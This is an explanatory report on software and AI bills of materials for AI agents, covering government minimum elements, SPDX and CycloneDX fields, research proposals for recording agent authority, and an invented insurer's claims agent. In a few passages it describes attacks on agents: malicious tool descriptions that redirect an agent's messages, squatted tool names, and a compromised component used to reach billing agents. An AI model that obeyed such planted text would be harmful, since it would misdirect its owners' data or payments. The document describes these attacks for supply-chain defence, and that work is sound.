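# Component inventories for AI agents: what they contribute to trust and business continuity decisions

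## What AI agents are built from, and how software inventories came about

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with some degree of independence. Few organisations build one from scratch. The model usually comes from one company, the software around it from another, and the tools and data from several more. A component inventory is a machine-readable record of those parts and how they depend on one another. Software developers have made such records, usually called software bills of materials (SBOMs), for more than a decade. Inventories for AI agents are newer and extend SBOMs.

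Organisations consult an inventory to decide whether to trust a component or its supplier. They also use it to plan for continuity, so that a service keeps running when a component fails or disappears, as when the Pentagon removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its systems. Both decisions require knowing what is in the system and where it came from, which takes some work to find out when the system is an agent.

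### The parts of an agent

In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). One of its invented scenarios concerns a customer support agent. The agent sorts incoming tickets and calls internal tools to look up account details, and its owner has plugged in a scheduling component from an outside company. A working version of that agent would need roughly these parts:

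| Part | Its job in the support agent | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the ticket and picks the next action | An AI company, most often as a hosted service |
| Orchestration software | Sends text to the model, carries out the actions it picks, and repeats until the task ends | The vendor of the agent product, or developers working from open-source libraries |
| Prompts | Hold the standing instructions, such as when to offer a refund | The vendor's templates, with the customer's own wording added |
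| Memory and retrieved data | Supply past tickets, product manuals and notes from earlier sessions | The organisation that runs the agent; for web pages, anyone at all |
| Tools and MCP servers | Look up an account, book a call | In-house developers, software vendors, open-source projects |
| Credentials | Let the agent into the account database | The organisation itself and the services it connects to |
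| Hosting | Provides the computers on which the rest runs | A cloud company or the product's vendor |

Suppliers are most concentrated in the first row. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and letters to the developers. Almost all of them ran on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Only AI developers in the United States and China ran their own models. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among model providers. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, supported only OpenAI's models. Staufer, Feng and colleagues warn that this shared dependence creates potential single points of failure, since a price rise, an outage or a drop in a model's safety would affect many products at once.

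Products further down the table have more suppliers, and no single party can see every component. Of the 30 products, 23 were fully closed source, so a buyer cannot read the orchestration code and must rely on the vendor's description of it. An agent built on Breeze is a joint product of HubSpot and its customer. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, as Staufer and colleagues point out, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Even OpenAI, which controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, has limited control over the outside tools and sites the agent uses.

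Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools. Twenty of the 30 indexed agents supported it. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and handed it to a body under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to WorkOS's *Everything your team needs to know about MCP in 2026*. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, an MCP server is a program that can offer an agent tools (functions for the model to call), resources (data to read) and prompts (ready-made message templates). The application that contains the model opens a separate connection to each server.

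According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a server can run as a local process or as a remote service, and the difference matters a lot for record-keeping. A local server is a program on the organisation's own machine, so the organisation can record its version and keep a copy. A remote server runs on another company's machine, and that company can change it at any time. The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes among its design principles that servers and clients "evolve independently". This is convenient for developers, but it also means that an agent's tools can change without any action by its owner.

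Credentials determine how much damage the other components in the table can do. In the agencies' scenario, the owner gives the scheduling component broad access at start-up without a proper review, and an attacker later compromises it. Because the agent still relies on earlier permission checks, the attacker can use sensitive account functions, and then moves into neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Booking appointments is a minor task, but the component becomes dangerous through the agent's authority, meaning what the agent is permitted to read, change, send, spend or delegate.

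### Components, dependencies and provenance

The vocabulary of component inventories comes from software security. A component is any part of a system that is supplied or versioned separately, such as a library, a dataset, a prompt or a hosted model. The supply chain is everyone who makes, alters or delivers those components, and the steps they take to do so. One component depends on another when it cannot work without the other.

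A transitive dependency is a component that a system relies on only because another of its components needs it. Suppose the support agent's scheduling component uses a library for handling time zones, and that library uses another for reading text files. The agent's owner chose the scheduling component and has probably never heard of either library, but a flaw in either can still affect the agent. Such chains can also grow after installation, because some tools and agents load new software packages while they run, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn.

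Provenance is the record of where a component came from, who made it and how it was changed. A component's name is not a reliable guide to its provenance. The same agencies describe "squatting", in which attackers publish a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name, so that an agent or developer fetches it by mistake. They advise organisations to keep a registry of trusted third-party components, restrict agents to approved tools and versions, and refer to the published SBOM guidance when buying an agent. Official advice on buying agents therefore already includes software inventories, although these were designed for ordinary programs.

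### From licence lists to a government baseline

An SBOM is an inventory of software components in a standard machine-readable format, and most SBOMs use one of two formats. It is structured as a tree because a program's components can contain components of their own, each of which should have its own entry or linked SBOM.

The older format is SPDX, now short for System Package Data Exchange. The copyright notice in OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX)* (2025) runs from 2010. According to the Linux Foundation, which leads the project, SPDX originally dealt with licensing, security and composition. Licensing mattered because a company that ships hundreds of open-source libraries has to honour the terms of each. An edition of SPDX became an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962, in 2021. Ecma International records that CycloneDX came out of OWASP, a community of software security specialists,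 in 2017. It is now also a standard, ECMA-424.

Both formats have since expanded beyond conventional software. OWASP dates CycloneDX's first support for AI to version 1.5, in June 2023. The second edition of the standard, Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), covers services and machine learning models as well as software and hardware. SPDX added entries for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. OWASP has announced CycloneDX 2.0, due in autumn 2026, which will be able to record what an agent may do and what observers have seen it do. The formats only define the fields, so someone still has to decide which ones a supplier must fill in.

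In the United States, that discussion began in 2018, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, convened software makers, buyers and security specialists. It became urgent on 12 May 2021, when Executive Order 14028, on cybersecurity, gave the department 60 days to publish minimum elements for an SBOM. The department published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) on 12 July.

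It set out seven data fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other unique identifiers, its dependency relationships, the author of the SBOM, and when the SBOM was written. Most of these fields identify exactly which piece of software an entry refers to, so that a program can match the entry against outside databases of known flaws or licences. SBOM authors could use the SPDX, CycloneDX or SWID tag format.

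In other respects, the department deliberately asked for little. An author had to list only the top level of dependencies, in enough detail for a reader to look for the rest. Recipients were to forgive occasional honest mistakes, because "starting today is better than waiting for perfection". In the short run, cloud providers, whose software runs on their own machines and changes often, had only to assert that they kept an SBOM internally.

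Five years later the practice was routine enough to draw a different complaint, that producing an SBOM is not enough. Allan Friedman, who led the US government's SBOM work, made this point in RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), a podcast whose sponsor he advises. He said that companies that once sold tools just for producing SBOMs had all moved on, having realised that "the point is not to have the SBOM, it's to use the SBOM".

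### The 2026 minimum elements

On 29 July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies, from 14 countries in all, replaced the 2021 text. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) keeps the seven original fields, some under new names, and adds ten. It creates no legal duty, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

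Two of the new fields hold a component's hash and the name of the algorithm that produced it. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If a file's hash matches the recorded value, one can be confident that it is the same file. A hash therefore identifies a component much more strongly than a name and version number do, but computing it requires the file. An SBOM author without access to the component's executable file should mark the hash as unknown. Customers who use a model over the internet normally lack that access.

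The licence field records the terms on which a component is available. It helps organisations avoid copyright claims, but the agencies observe that wrong or fraudulent licence information can also affect whether an organisation may rely on the software or get support for it.

Another new field, the generation context, records whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build (the step that turns source code into a runnable program). SBOMs made at different stages can differ because, as the US Department of Commerce explained in 2021, the build may pull in a slightly different version of a component from the one expected from the source code.

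The author's digital signature shows who signed the SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is correct. CISA and its partners place accuracy and completeness outside the minimum elements, and suggest that organisations use other tools to look for unlisted components. The remaining five additions are administrative details: the SBOM's version, the name and version of its data format, and the name and version of the tool that generated it.

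The changes to practice probably matter more than the fields. An SBOM should now cover all the components of the target software, including transitive dependencies, whereas the 2021 minimum required only top-level ones. An author may do this by linking to other SBOMs, provided the recipient can open them. An SBOM may leave out files that are not code. Authors may include configuration files that bear on security, but they don't have to. This exemption is awkward for agents because a prompt kept in a text file can steer an agent as surely as its code does, and an SBOM could omit that prompt and still meet the minimum.

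The agencies also changed how authors report missing information. The 2021 text already required them to identify "known unknowns" by distinguishing a component with no further dependencies from one whose dependencies nobody had traced. The 2026 text adds that an author who leaves a required field empty should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. If a supplier does not know what is in its own product, the buyer has learned something about the supplier, and asking again will not help much. The buyer can negotiate if the supplier is withholding the information, and the agencies want authors to have a process for questions about redacted security information. A recipient may treat an SBOM that withholds essential component data as incomplete.

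The agencies also think tools have improved enough for recipients to expect accurate data, and a buyer may now count errors against a supplier when assessing risk. Each new version or update of the software should have its own SBOM.

That last expectation fits a product that changes a few times a year, but it fits cloud services less well, as CISA and its partners acknowledge. Providers change hosted software so often that issuing a new SBOM each time might overwhelm both the provider and the customer, who also share responsibility for security. The agencies suggest that a provider could serve snapshots through an automated interface, and they leave further specification to future work. They say the minimum elements apply to AI because AI is software, but buyers may want more, such as the documentation that AI engineers call model cards and data cards. The 2026 text adds no fields for AI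 and refers readers to separate guidance on AI inventories that the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published in May. Both the cloud and the AI limitations apply to an agent that runs on a hosted model and calls remote MCP servers.

The main argument for SBOMs is that when someone reports a new flaw in a component, an organisation can search its SBOMs to learn whether it has that component, and where. Companies faced this question in December 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. A program that contains a flawed component may still be unaffected because it never runs the faulty code, and suppliers can issue separate advisories to say so. The agencies go further and claim that if the SBOM does not list the flawed component, the recipient should be able to rule out being affected. The US Department of Commerce had called this the ability to "prove the negative",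 and noted that it requires a complete or nearly complete map of dependencies. If a branch of that map is marked unknown, the recipient cannot rule out that the component lies beneath it.

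## What an inventory of an AI agent records

A search of an inventory can find only what the inventory has fields for. Ordinary SBOM fields suit the software libraries inside an agent, but there is no obvious field for the data used to develop a model, the standing instructions in a prompt, or a credential that lets the agent pay a bill. Governments and standards bodies have drawn up fields for models and data, but most of the work so far on prompts, permissions and credentials consists of research proposals from 2026.

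### The G7 minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, produced the most official list with the European Commission. The list has seven clusters containing 50 pieces of information, which the group calls elements, in addition to the ordinary SBOM fields. The agencies stress that the elements create no requirements, although ANSSI, the French agency, calls them "minimum requirements" in its announcement of 13 May, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

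| Cluster | Elements | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the inventory, when, with which tool, and at what stage of development |
| System | 9 | What the AI system contains, who produced it and where its data goes |
| Models | 13 | Which models it uses, who made them, how, and on what licence terms |
| Datasets | 10 | Where the data behind a model came from and how sensitive it is |
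| Infrastructure | 2 | Which software and hardware the system needs in order to run |
| Security | 4 | Which protections and certifications the producer claims, and where to look up known flaws |
| Performance indicators | 2 | How the system scores on security tests and how reliably it operates |

The ten metadata elements describe the inventory itself. Each has a counterpart in the 2026 SBOM minimum elements, so a supplier that already issues good SBOMs needs little extra work to provide them.

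A reader learns most about an agent from the system elements. "System data flow" covers the connections between parts, including the outside services the system calls and the protocols agents use to communicate with one another. "System data usage" covers what happens to the data, such as whether a provider logs it or uses it to improve a model. For the customer support agent described earlier, a reader could learn that the company sends customers' tickets to a model provider's servers, and whether the provider keeps them.

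Several of the thirteen model elements identify the model. The producer element can name more than one company, because one may have trained the model and another adapted it. The hash covers the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. A description element covers known limitations and lineage, meaning the earlier models this one was derived from. Lineage is useful to a buyer because developers often adapt an existing model and release it under a new name. A company that has ruled out a particular model could learn from the lineage that a product contains a descendant of it.

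The dataset elements cover how the dataset's makers obtained the data (for example, by crawling the web or under a commercial agreement), how they cleaned and labelled it, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material. The working group's examples concern data for training and evaluating models. The elements are less suited to the documents an agent reads while it works. An author could list the document store in the system cluster, where the group gives databases as an example of a component, but that cluster has no element for the documents' origin or sensitivity.

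The other three clusters contain little detail. A single element, infrastructure software, covers everything the system needs to run, from firmware and libraries to "tools used by the AI system", the list's closest match to an agent's tools. The security cluster can record the producer's protections and certifications, a link to the producer's policy for reporting flaws, and a link to a database of known flaws. The performance indicators include uptime and the time taken to resolve incidents, which would help a customer plan for outages if the supplier reports them honestly.

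The list has no element for an agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), memory or credentials. Access controls appear only as an example of a security control, and a supplier can truthfully report having them without revealing what they allow the agent to do.

The working group considered an element for a system's level of autonomy. It recognised that this could help readers judge how much damage a compromise might do, and that it might matter more as agents develop. It left the element out because different jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules. The omission is understandable given that seven governments had to agree, but it can leave an important difference between agents unrecorded. For example, an agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve and one that pays them out itself could have almost identical entries under the 50 elements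 if they use the same model, libraries and data.

The rules on missing information are also incomplete. The group tells authors to write "unknown" when they lack a version number for the system, the model or the inventory tool, or when they cannot compute a model's hash. It gives them no way to mark information that a supplier has but will not share. Two months later, CISA and its partners added a distinction between unknown and withheld information for ordinary SBOMs.

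### The case for a shorter list

A month after the G7 list appeared, *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argued that the list could not serve as a baseline. The paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, counts 48 fields in the list rather than 50 and does not explain the difference.

They object partly because the list describes itself as "not mandatory". This argument seems weak to me, because the 2026 SBOM minimum elements create no legal duty either, and a buyer can still measure a supplier against them.

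Their complaint about vagueness is stronger. They call elements such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties" open-ended at best, and think some would need considerable standardisation work before different organisations could fill them in consistently. The G7's examples of security controls range from encryption and input filters to "administrative measures", so two suppliers could both answer honestly and leave a buyer with nothing to compare. Several other elements can be filled in with a link to documentation, which a person can follow but a program searching the inventories of 200 systems for one training method cannot rely on.

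Friedman and Leiserson also criticize the agencies for not using the open process, involving software makers and buyers, that produced the first SBOM elements. Friedman ran that process, so he could be expected to prefer it. Still, suppliers know better than governments which information they can obtain, so consulting them would help avoid fields that most suppliers would leave empty.

The proposed alternative starts from a full SBOM, including the software that runs the agent and connects its tools. It adds 18 "foundational" fields, nine for each dataset and nine for each model, and sets aside five more as useful but not yet ready for general use.

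| Purpose | For each dataset | For each model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name; version or date; location | Name; version; identifiers |
| Integrity | Hash or equivalent | Hash or equivalent |
| Governance | Sensitivity; licence | Licence |
| Provenance | Supplier; creator; supporting documents | Supplier; original developer; lineage; supporting documents |
| Set aside for now | Original sources; lineage; country of origin; processing history | Role in the system |

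Even the simple fields have complications. People give datasets nicknames, and a folder of documents that staff edit every day has no stable version, so Friedman and Leiserson would accept a dated release instead. They separate a model's supplier from its original developer because many organisations download models from a third party, and either company could be the source of a problem. One of the fields they set aside is country of origin, because modern datasets often combine material from many countries.

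The gaps are hardest to fill for the most popular models, because many developers of large commercial models treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson would keep these fields anyway and have whoever compiles the inventory record each gap as a known unknown, in the hope that customers will press for answers. Their draft legislation therefore asks officials to consider 21 fields, including the four difficult ones for datasets.

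This shorter list suits agents better than the G7 text in one respect, because it expressly covers data that a system retrieves while it works. An inventory would therefore have to record a supplier, a date and a sensitivity label for the support agent's product manuals. But the shorter list has no field for authority either. Friedman and Leiserson put off listing security controls and permitted uses until the industry has a common vocabulary for them.

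### How SPDX and CycloneDX encode models and datasets

A data format defines where a program will look for each item on a list of elements to record. The SPDX format handles models and datasets through profiles, which are sets of fields that an author can add to the common core.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers wrote the AI and Dataset profiles. The working group began in 2021 and had held 82 meetings with 92 participants by May 2024. It considered 103 candidate fields and kept only those that were relevant, that it had a way to represent, and that members agreed were necessary. This left 20 fields for AI and 18 for datasets. The paper gives the total as 36, so two fields presumably belong to both profiles.

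The group put adoption ahead of completeness, and only five fields are compulsory for a model and six for a dataset. All five compulsory model fields come from the parts of SPDX that already described ordinary software, so an author can fill them in without giving any information about training or limitations. SPDX's *AI* profile also requires the author to link each model to exactly one concluded licence, meaning the licence the author has decided applies.

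SPDX treats a model as a special kind of software package, so a model entry inherits fields such as the package's version. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists the fields that a model entry adds, including optional free-text fields for limitations and for information about training. A supplier might write one sentence in these fields or ten pages. Software can check that a field is filled in, but a person has to judge whether the answer is any good.

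CycloneDX 1.7, the current version, has a component type for models called "machine-learning-model". OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, gives an example entry for Qwen-7B, which anyone can download from the model-hosting website Hugging Face. The entry lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face as the supplier. It identifies the model with a package URL, a standard address that contains the hosting site, the owner, the model's name and a code for one exact snapshot of the files. The code works better than a version number because model developers often don't use version numbers consistently.

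A downloaded model is usually a folder of files. The Qwen-7B folder contains settings, several large weight files and Python code. The guide shows how to list each file under the model and declare whether the list is complete. The Python code matters for security because it can run on the user's machine like any other program. Developers compress models to run them on smaller computers, and the guide gives the compressed copies separate identifiers. An organisation normally runs only one of those copies, so a record of the original would identify the wrong file.

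An author records a model's lineage by listing its ancestors in a "pedigree" entry. The guide's example is a version of Llama 3.2 from the company Unsloth, with Meta's original as its ancestor. The ancestor's identifier has no version, so a reader can tell which model Unsloth started from but not which snapshot.

In CycloneDX, a dataset can be described inside the model's entry, which suits private data or a small extract, or in a separate entry that the model's entry points to. OWASP CycloneDX prefers separate entries for most security work because they can hold the dataset's full provenance.

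Neither format guarantees that the values make sense. In one of the guide's examples, Qwen-7B scores 58.2 on a general-knowledge test, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The interval should contain the score but doesn't. A program that checked only whether each value was in the right place would accept the entry.

### Proposals for recording authority

Several researchers have tried to add what the official lists omit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes an Agent Bill of Materials, which extends an SBOM to model weights, prompts, initial memory and MCP servers. Its required fields include the system prompt's source and a hash of the prompt. The hash lets a reader detect changes to the prompt without the owner having to disclose its wording.

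Chu's sample entry for an MCP server has a name, a version and a hash, much like an entry for a software package, but it also lists the server's permissions, which in this example are to read one folder and write to another. The entry includes the date of the last security review, which would help a buyer notice if nobody had examined a tool for two years.

Customers cannot hash the weights of a hosted model, so Chu suggests that the provider issue a certificate. It would tie the model's name to a particular version of the online service, much as a website's certificate ties its address to an encryption key. Chu acknowledges that customers would still depend on the provider's honesty. Chu calls the proposal conceptual, though the survey comes with a draft schema and a program that checks records against it.

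*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) contains a similar design for skills, which are packaged abilities an agent can load. Each entry includes the permissions the skill declares, its dependencies and a trust score. The records follow CycloneDX 1.6, so companies could load them into the vulnerability software they already use.

A list of permissions omits tool descriptions, which matter particularly for agents because the model reads them and may act on them. A description that contains the words "always send to", followed by an address, can redirect an agent's messages without any change to its permissions. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) therefore proposes a Semantic MCP-BOM that records the descriptions. It also marks risky inputs, such as a payment address or a message's recipient, and labels each tool as a source of sensitive data, a "sink" that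 can send data out or take a consequential action, or both. Other fields show whether the server checks its inputs and keeps logs.

Hao and Tan tested whether these fields help to find four kinds of flaw, using 24 cases, half of which contained the flaw being tested for. The checks caught no flaws when the records held only component names or only the technical format of each tool's inputs, because those records lacked the information the checks needed. With the full semantic record, the checks caught all 12 flaws but also raised false alarms on nine of the 12 sound cases. Their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of flaws found, was 0.727, compared with 0.667 for a checker that raised an alarm every time. The fields give a reviewer something to examine, but the automatic checks are not yet good enough to replace the reviewer.

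Hao and Tan also derive a risk score from the record:

Residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

Exposure is a weighted count of a server's sensitive functions, and control coverage is the fraction of that exposure that safeguards address. An email server with an exposure of 14 and coverage of 0.25 has a residual risk of 10.5. Better safeguards raised its coverage to 0.70 and cut the residual risk to 4.2 without removing any of the server's functions. Hao and Tan set the weights by hand, so the scores are better for comparing versions of one server than for comparing products.

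Even then, a lower risk score may not mean that attacks succeed less often. For a document server, the residual risk fell from 15.75 to 5.40 after similar improvements, but the success rate in a small set of trial attacks rose from 8.3 to 25 percent. Hao and Tan attribute this to changes in the agent's behaviour that fixed rules do not capture.

### AgentRiskBOM and its evaluation

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to record an agent's authority. It refers to existing SBOMs and AIBOMs for software and models, and adds what the agent may do with them. It records how far the agent can act without a person, which tools it has and how dangerous they are, what it remembers and for how long, and how broad its credentials are. Other fields show which actions need human approval, whether the agent has an emergency stop, and whether its logs would let investigators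 reconstruct an incident. Whoever fills in the record can mark a field as unknown, so a company can produce a valid record without disclosing its prompts.

Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT, OpenHands and CrewAI, and assembled 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as an agent sending an email that nobody approved. They compared AgentRiskBOM with other kinds of inventory on 16 "capability dimensions", giving one point for full coverage and half a point for partial coverage. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, an ML-BOM (a record centred on one machine learning model) scored 2.0, an AIBOM 1.5 and an SBOM 1.0.

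The gap is real, but much of its size comes from the choice of dimensions. Thirteen of the 16 concern agents specifically, and the other inventories score zero on all 13. Dutta and Moharir's own software calculates two of these, a risk-rated comparison of versions and a score for forensic readiness, so other formats were unlikely to offer them. They also give AIBOMs no credit for listing software dependencies, although the G7 agencies and Friedman and Leiserson both expect an AIBOM to come with a full SBOM. Correcting that would raise the AIBOM's score to 2.5, which is still far behind. The G7 agencies' decision to leave out autonomy also supports the basic claim that existing inventories record too little about authority.

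The comparison of risk categories has a similar weakness. AgentRiskBOM made 100 percent of the applicable categories visible, against 10.5 percent for an SBOM and 20.9 percent for an AIBOM. A category counts as visible if the record has the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. Dutta and Moharir chose the categories, decided which fields each one needed, and designed a record with those fields, so the perfect score shows that their design is consistent. Testing whether it helps reviewers would require giving them different kinds of record and counting the risks they find.

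In a third test, Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their software compared the old and new versions and identified every change correctly. They edited only the declared records and did not observe a running agent. If an administrator widened a real agent's access to a database but forgot to update its record, the two versions would match and the software would report nothing. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations. It could work well as a checkpoint before release if an organisation generated the record from the agent's actual settings.

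Dutta and Moharir's records for real agents were on average more than 75 percent complete for each of the three types of agent in their sample, so developers' public documentation evidently contains much of the necessary information. The documentation also revealed weak logging. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 for how well investigators could reconstruct an incident, and agents that answer questions from documents averaged 21.0. The overall risk labels are less dependable. When Dutta and Moharir rescored the agents with a different formula, the ranking was broadly similar, but the label, such as "Moderate" or "High", matched only 46 percent of the time. A buyer should look at the individual fields before relying on a label.

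These proposals overlap, and a supplier is unlikely to maintain several of them. Suppliers may settle on CycloneDX 2.0 because it has fields for the tools an agent may call and the points at which it needs human approval. OWASP also plans to attach to each claim a record of who made it and the evidence behind it, so that a supplier's statement and an auditor's could appear side by side. OWASP expected Ecma to approve version 2.0 in December 2026.

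### An example: an insurer's claims agent

Suppose that an invented insurer, Northmere Mutual, uses an agent to settle small claims for damaged household goods. The agent reads a claim, finds the customer's policy, checks the price of a repair and pays. A short record of it, combining fields from the official lists and the research proposals, might look like this:

| Component | Recorded details | Known unknowns |
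|---|---|---|
| Claims agent, version 3.2 | Made by Northmere; depends on all the components below; linked SBOM for its software; human approval for payments above €500, enforced only by the prompt | None declared |
| Hosted language model | Supplier, model name and dated version; receives the text of claims | Hash: unknown. Training data and lineage: withheld |
| Open-weight embedding model | Download address and exact snapshot; hash of the weights; licence; name of the model it derives from | Version of that earlier model: unknown. Sources of training data: unknown |
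| Document store | Policy wordings, past claims and customers' attachments; snapshot of 1 December 2026; personal and medical data | Original authors of the attachments: unknown |
| Policy-lookup MCP server, local | Version 1.8.2; hash; linked SBOM; may read policy records | Dependencies of one library: unknown |
| Repair-price MCP server, remote | Supplier and address; hash of the tool descriptions on 1 December 2026; receives photographs of damaged goods | Software version and dependencies: withheld |
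| System prompt | Hash; written by the claims department from template 14 | Wording: withheld from outside readers |
| Payment credential | Name of the credential, without the secret itself; may pay up to €5,000 at a time from the claims account | Daily limit at the bank: unknown |

The embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that the agent can search documents by meaning. Northmere has its own copy, so it can record the exact file. Northmere knows much less about the hosted model, which has far more influence over whether a customer gets paid.

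The €500 limit on what Northmere's agent can pay without a person's approval exists only as an instruction in the prompt, and the credential would let a payment of €5,000 through. This is the most important finding, and it comes from reading the two rows together. Northmere's managers may believe that the agent cannot exceed the limit, but a model can misread an instruction or follow a conflicting one from an attacker. An inventory limited to the G7 elements or IST's foundational fields would have no dedicated place for either figure, and nobody can recover the prompt's wording from its hash.

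Northmere could address two of the known unknowns by making an SBOM a condition of renewing its contract with the repair-price supplier and by asking its bank about the daily limit. But it will never learn who wrote every document that customers attach to their claims, so it should treat the attachments as untrusted, especially since the same agent can make payments. In Hao and Tan's terms, the document store is a source and the payment function is a sink, and the record shows that a path between them is possible.

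Northmere could easily record the models and the document store in SPDX or CycloneDX. The approval rule and the credential's spending limit are harder to record, because CycloneDX 1.7 has no agreed fields for an agent's authority. Northmere could add both as custom properties under its own names. Its own software would then find them, but a customer's or regulator's software would not be set up to look for those names.

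## How inventories are produced, and how complete they are

Somebody could type the eight rows of the invented Northmere record by hand, but the linked SBOMs can be too long for that. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined JavaScript projects that had, on average, more than 1,100 dependencies each. Organisations therefore use programs to generate most of an inventory. These programs work from different evidence, so each finds different parts of an agent.

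| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading source code and package files | Declared libraries; in agent code, also models, prompts, tools and approval rules | Tools the agent picks up while running; libraries that developers copied in without declaring them |
| Recording the build | The exact versions that went into the program | Remote services; packages that load later |
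| Analysing the finished software | What the supplier shipped, even if the source code is secret | Software that left no package records; anything on another company's machines |
| Collecting metadata from training systems and model pages | Model versions, training settings, test scores, licences | Whatever the developers never logged or published |
| Searching for agents already in use | Agents and MCP servers that no project lists | Short-lived agents; agents in a provider's cloud |

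### Source code, builds and finished software

A developer lists the libraries a program needs in a file called a manifest, often with a range of acceptable versions. A package manager then chooses exact versions, adds the transitive dependencies and writes the result to a lockfile. Most SBOM generators depend heavily on the lockfile. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three popular generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. When they removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. An empty SBOM is worse than an error message, since a recipient could take it to mean that the program has no dependencies. Without lockfiles, cdxgen installed the JavaScript libraries itself and came close to a full list, but for Rust it read only the manifest and found 3.2 percent of the packages.

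Ordinary generators also miss most of what makes a program an agent. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built AgentFlow, an analyser that recognises how five popular frameworks define agents in Python. In their example, one line of code gives a research agent a search tool, another lets it hand work to a second agent, and a third requires approval before the second agent sends an email. AgentFlow turns these lines into a graph showing that a request to the first agent may lead the second to send an email, and that the email requires approval. Run on Northmere's code, such an analyser would find no approval rule between the agent and the payment function, which would strongly suggest that the €500 limit exists only in the prompt.

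On a sample of 100 projects, AgentFlow listed 784 agents, Drako's generator 141, Cisco's 17 and Trusera's none. Trusera's inventory was still the longest, with 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages. These counts come from a test that AgentFlow's own developers designed, and they show more about what each generator looks for than about how often it is right. The developers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not flagged as risky, and found nine that it should have flagged. It missed them mainly because the programs attached tools while running or wrapped them in custom code. AgentFlow also needs the source code, which the buyer of a closed product doesn't have.

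A generator that runs during the build can record the versions the package manager actually selected. Bhuiyan and colleagues used a similar approach to find out what a sample of Python projects contained. They installed each project's libraries in a clean environment and listed what was installed. The method takes time and requires a working installation. Prado and colleagues had to drop 140 of the 3,466 projects they collected because a fresh installation could not produce a lockfile. Recipients often cannot tell whether an SBOM came from a build. Of the three generators in that study, only cdxgen filled in the generation context, and it always gave "pre-build".

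Buyers without the source code can scan the finished software, for example a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Scanners mostly look for the records that package managers leave. According to *Software Dark Matter* (2026), many popular images contain manually installed software that common generators overlook. Generators can also guess from file names, as cdxgen does for libraries that developers copied into a source folder. It gives these guesses a confidence of 0.25, compared with 1.0 for a lockfile entry. One guess was a package called "for" with the version number "license", so the low score seems appropriate.

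### How AIGen documents a model

Companies that train or adapt their own models often log the work, and a generator can reuse those logs. Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, describe a generator built on MLflow, a program that stores the settings, test scores and resulting model version from each training run. Suppose Northmere had trained a small model to spot suspicious claims. AIGen would document it in five steps:

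1. Northmere's engineers write a settings file. It names the record's author, the SPDX fields to fill, the sources to try for each field in order of preference, and the language model that AIGen may use.
2. AIGen loads a collector for each source. Four are available, for MLflow, the code-hosting site GitHub, the data-science site Kaggle, and Hugging Face.
3. The collectors gather the values. The MLflow collector copies the logged settings and scores directly. The GitHub collector passes training scripts and documentation to a language model, which writes a summary. If a source fails or returns nothing, AIGen tries the next one on the list.
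4. AIGen converts the values into an SPDX 3.0 file.
5. It checks the file against the format's rules and logs any missing required fields for a person to fix, without stopping the process.

Fixed rules handle facts that already exist as data, and the language model fills in fields that somebody would otherwise have to write, such as a model's limitations. For licences, AIGen compares several sources and, if the answer is still unclear, enters "NoAssertion" to mark the licence as unknown. A language model with too little information may instead write something plausible but wrong.

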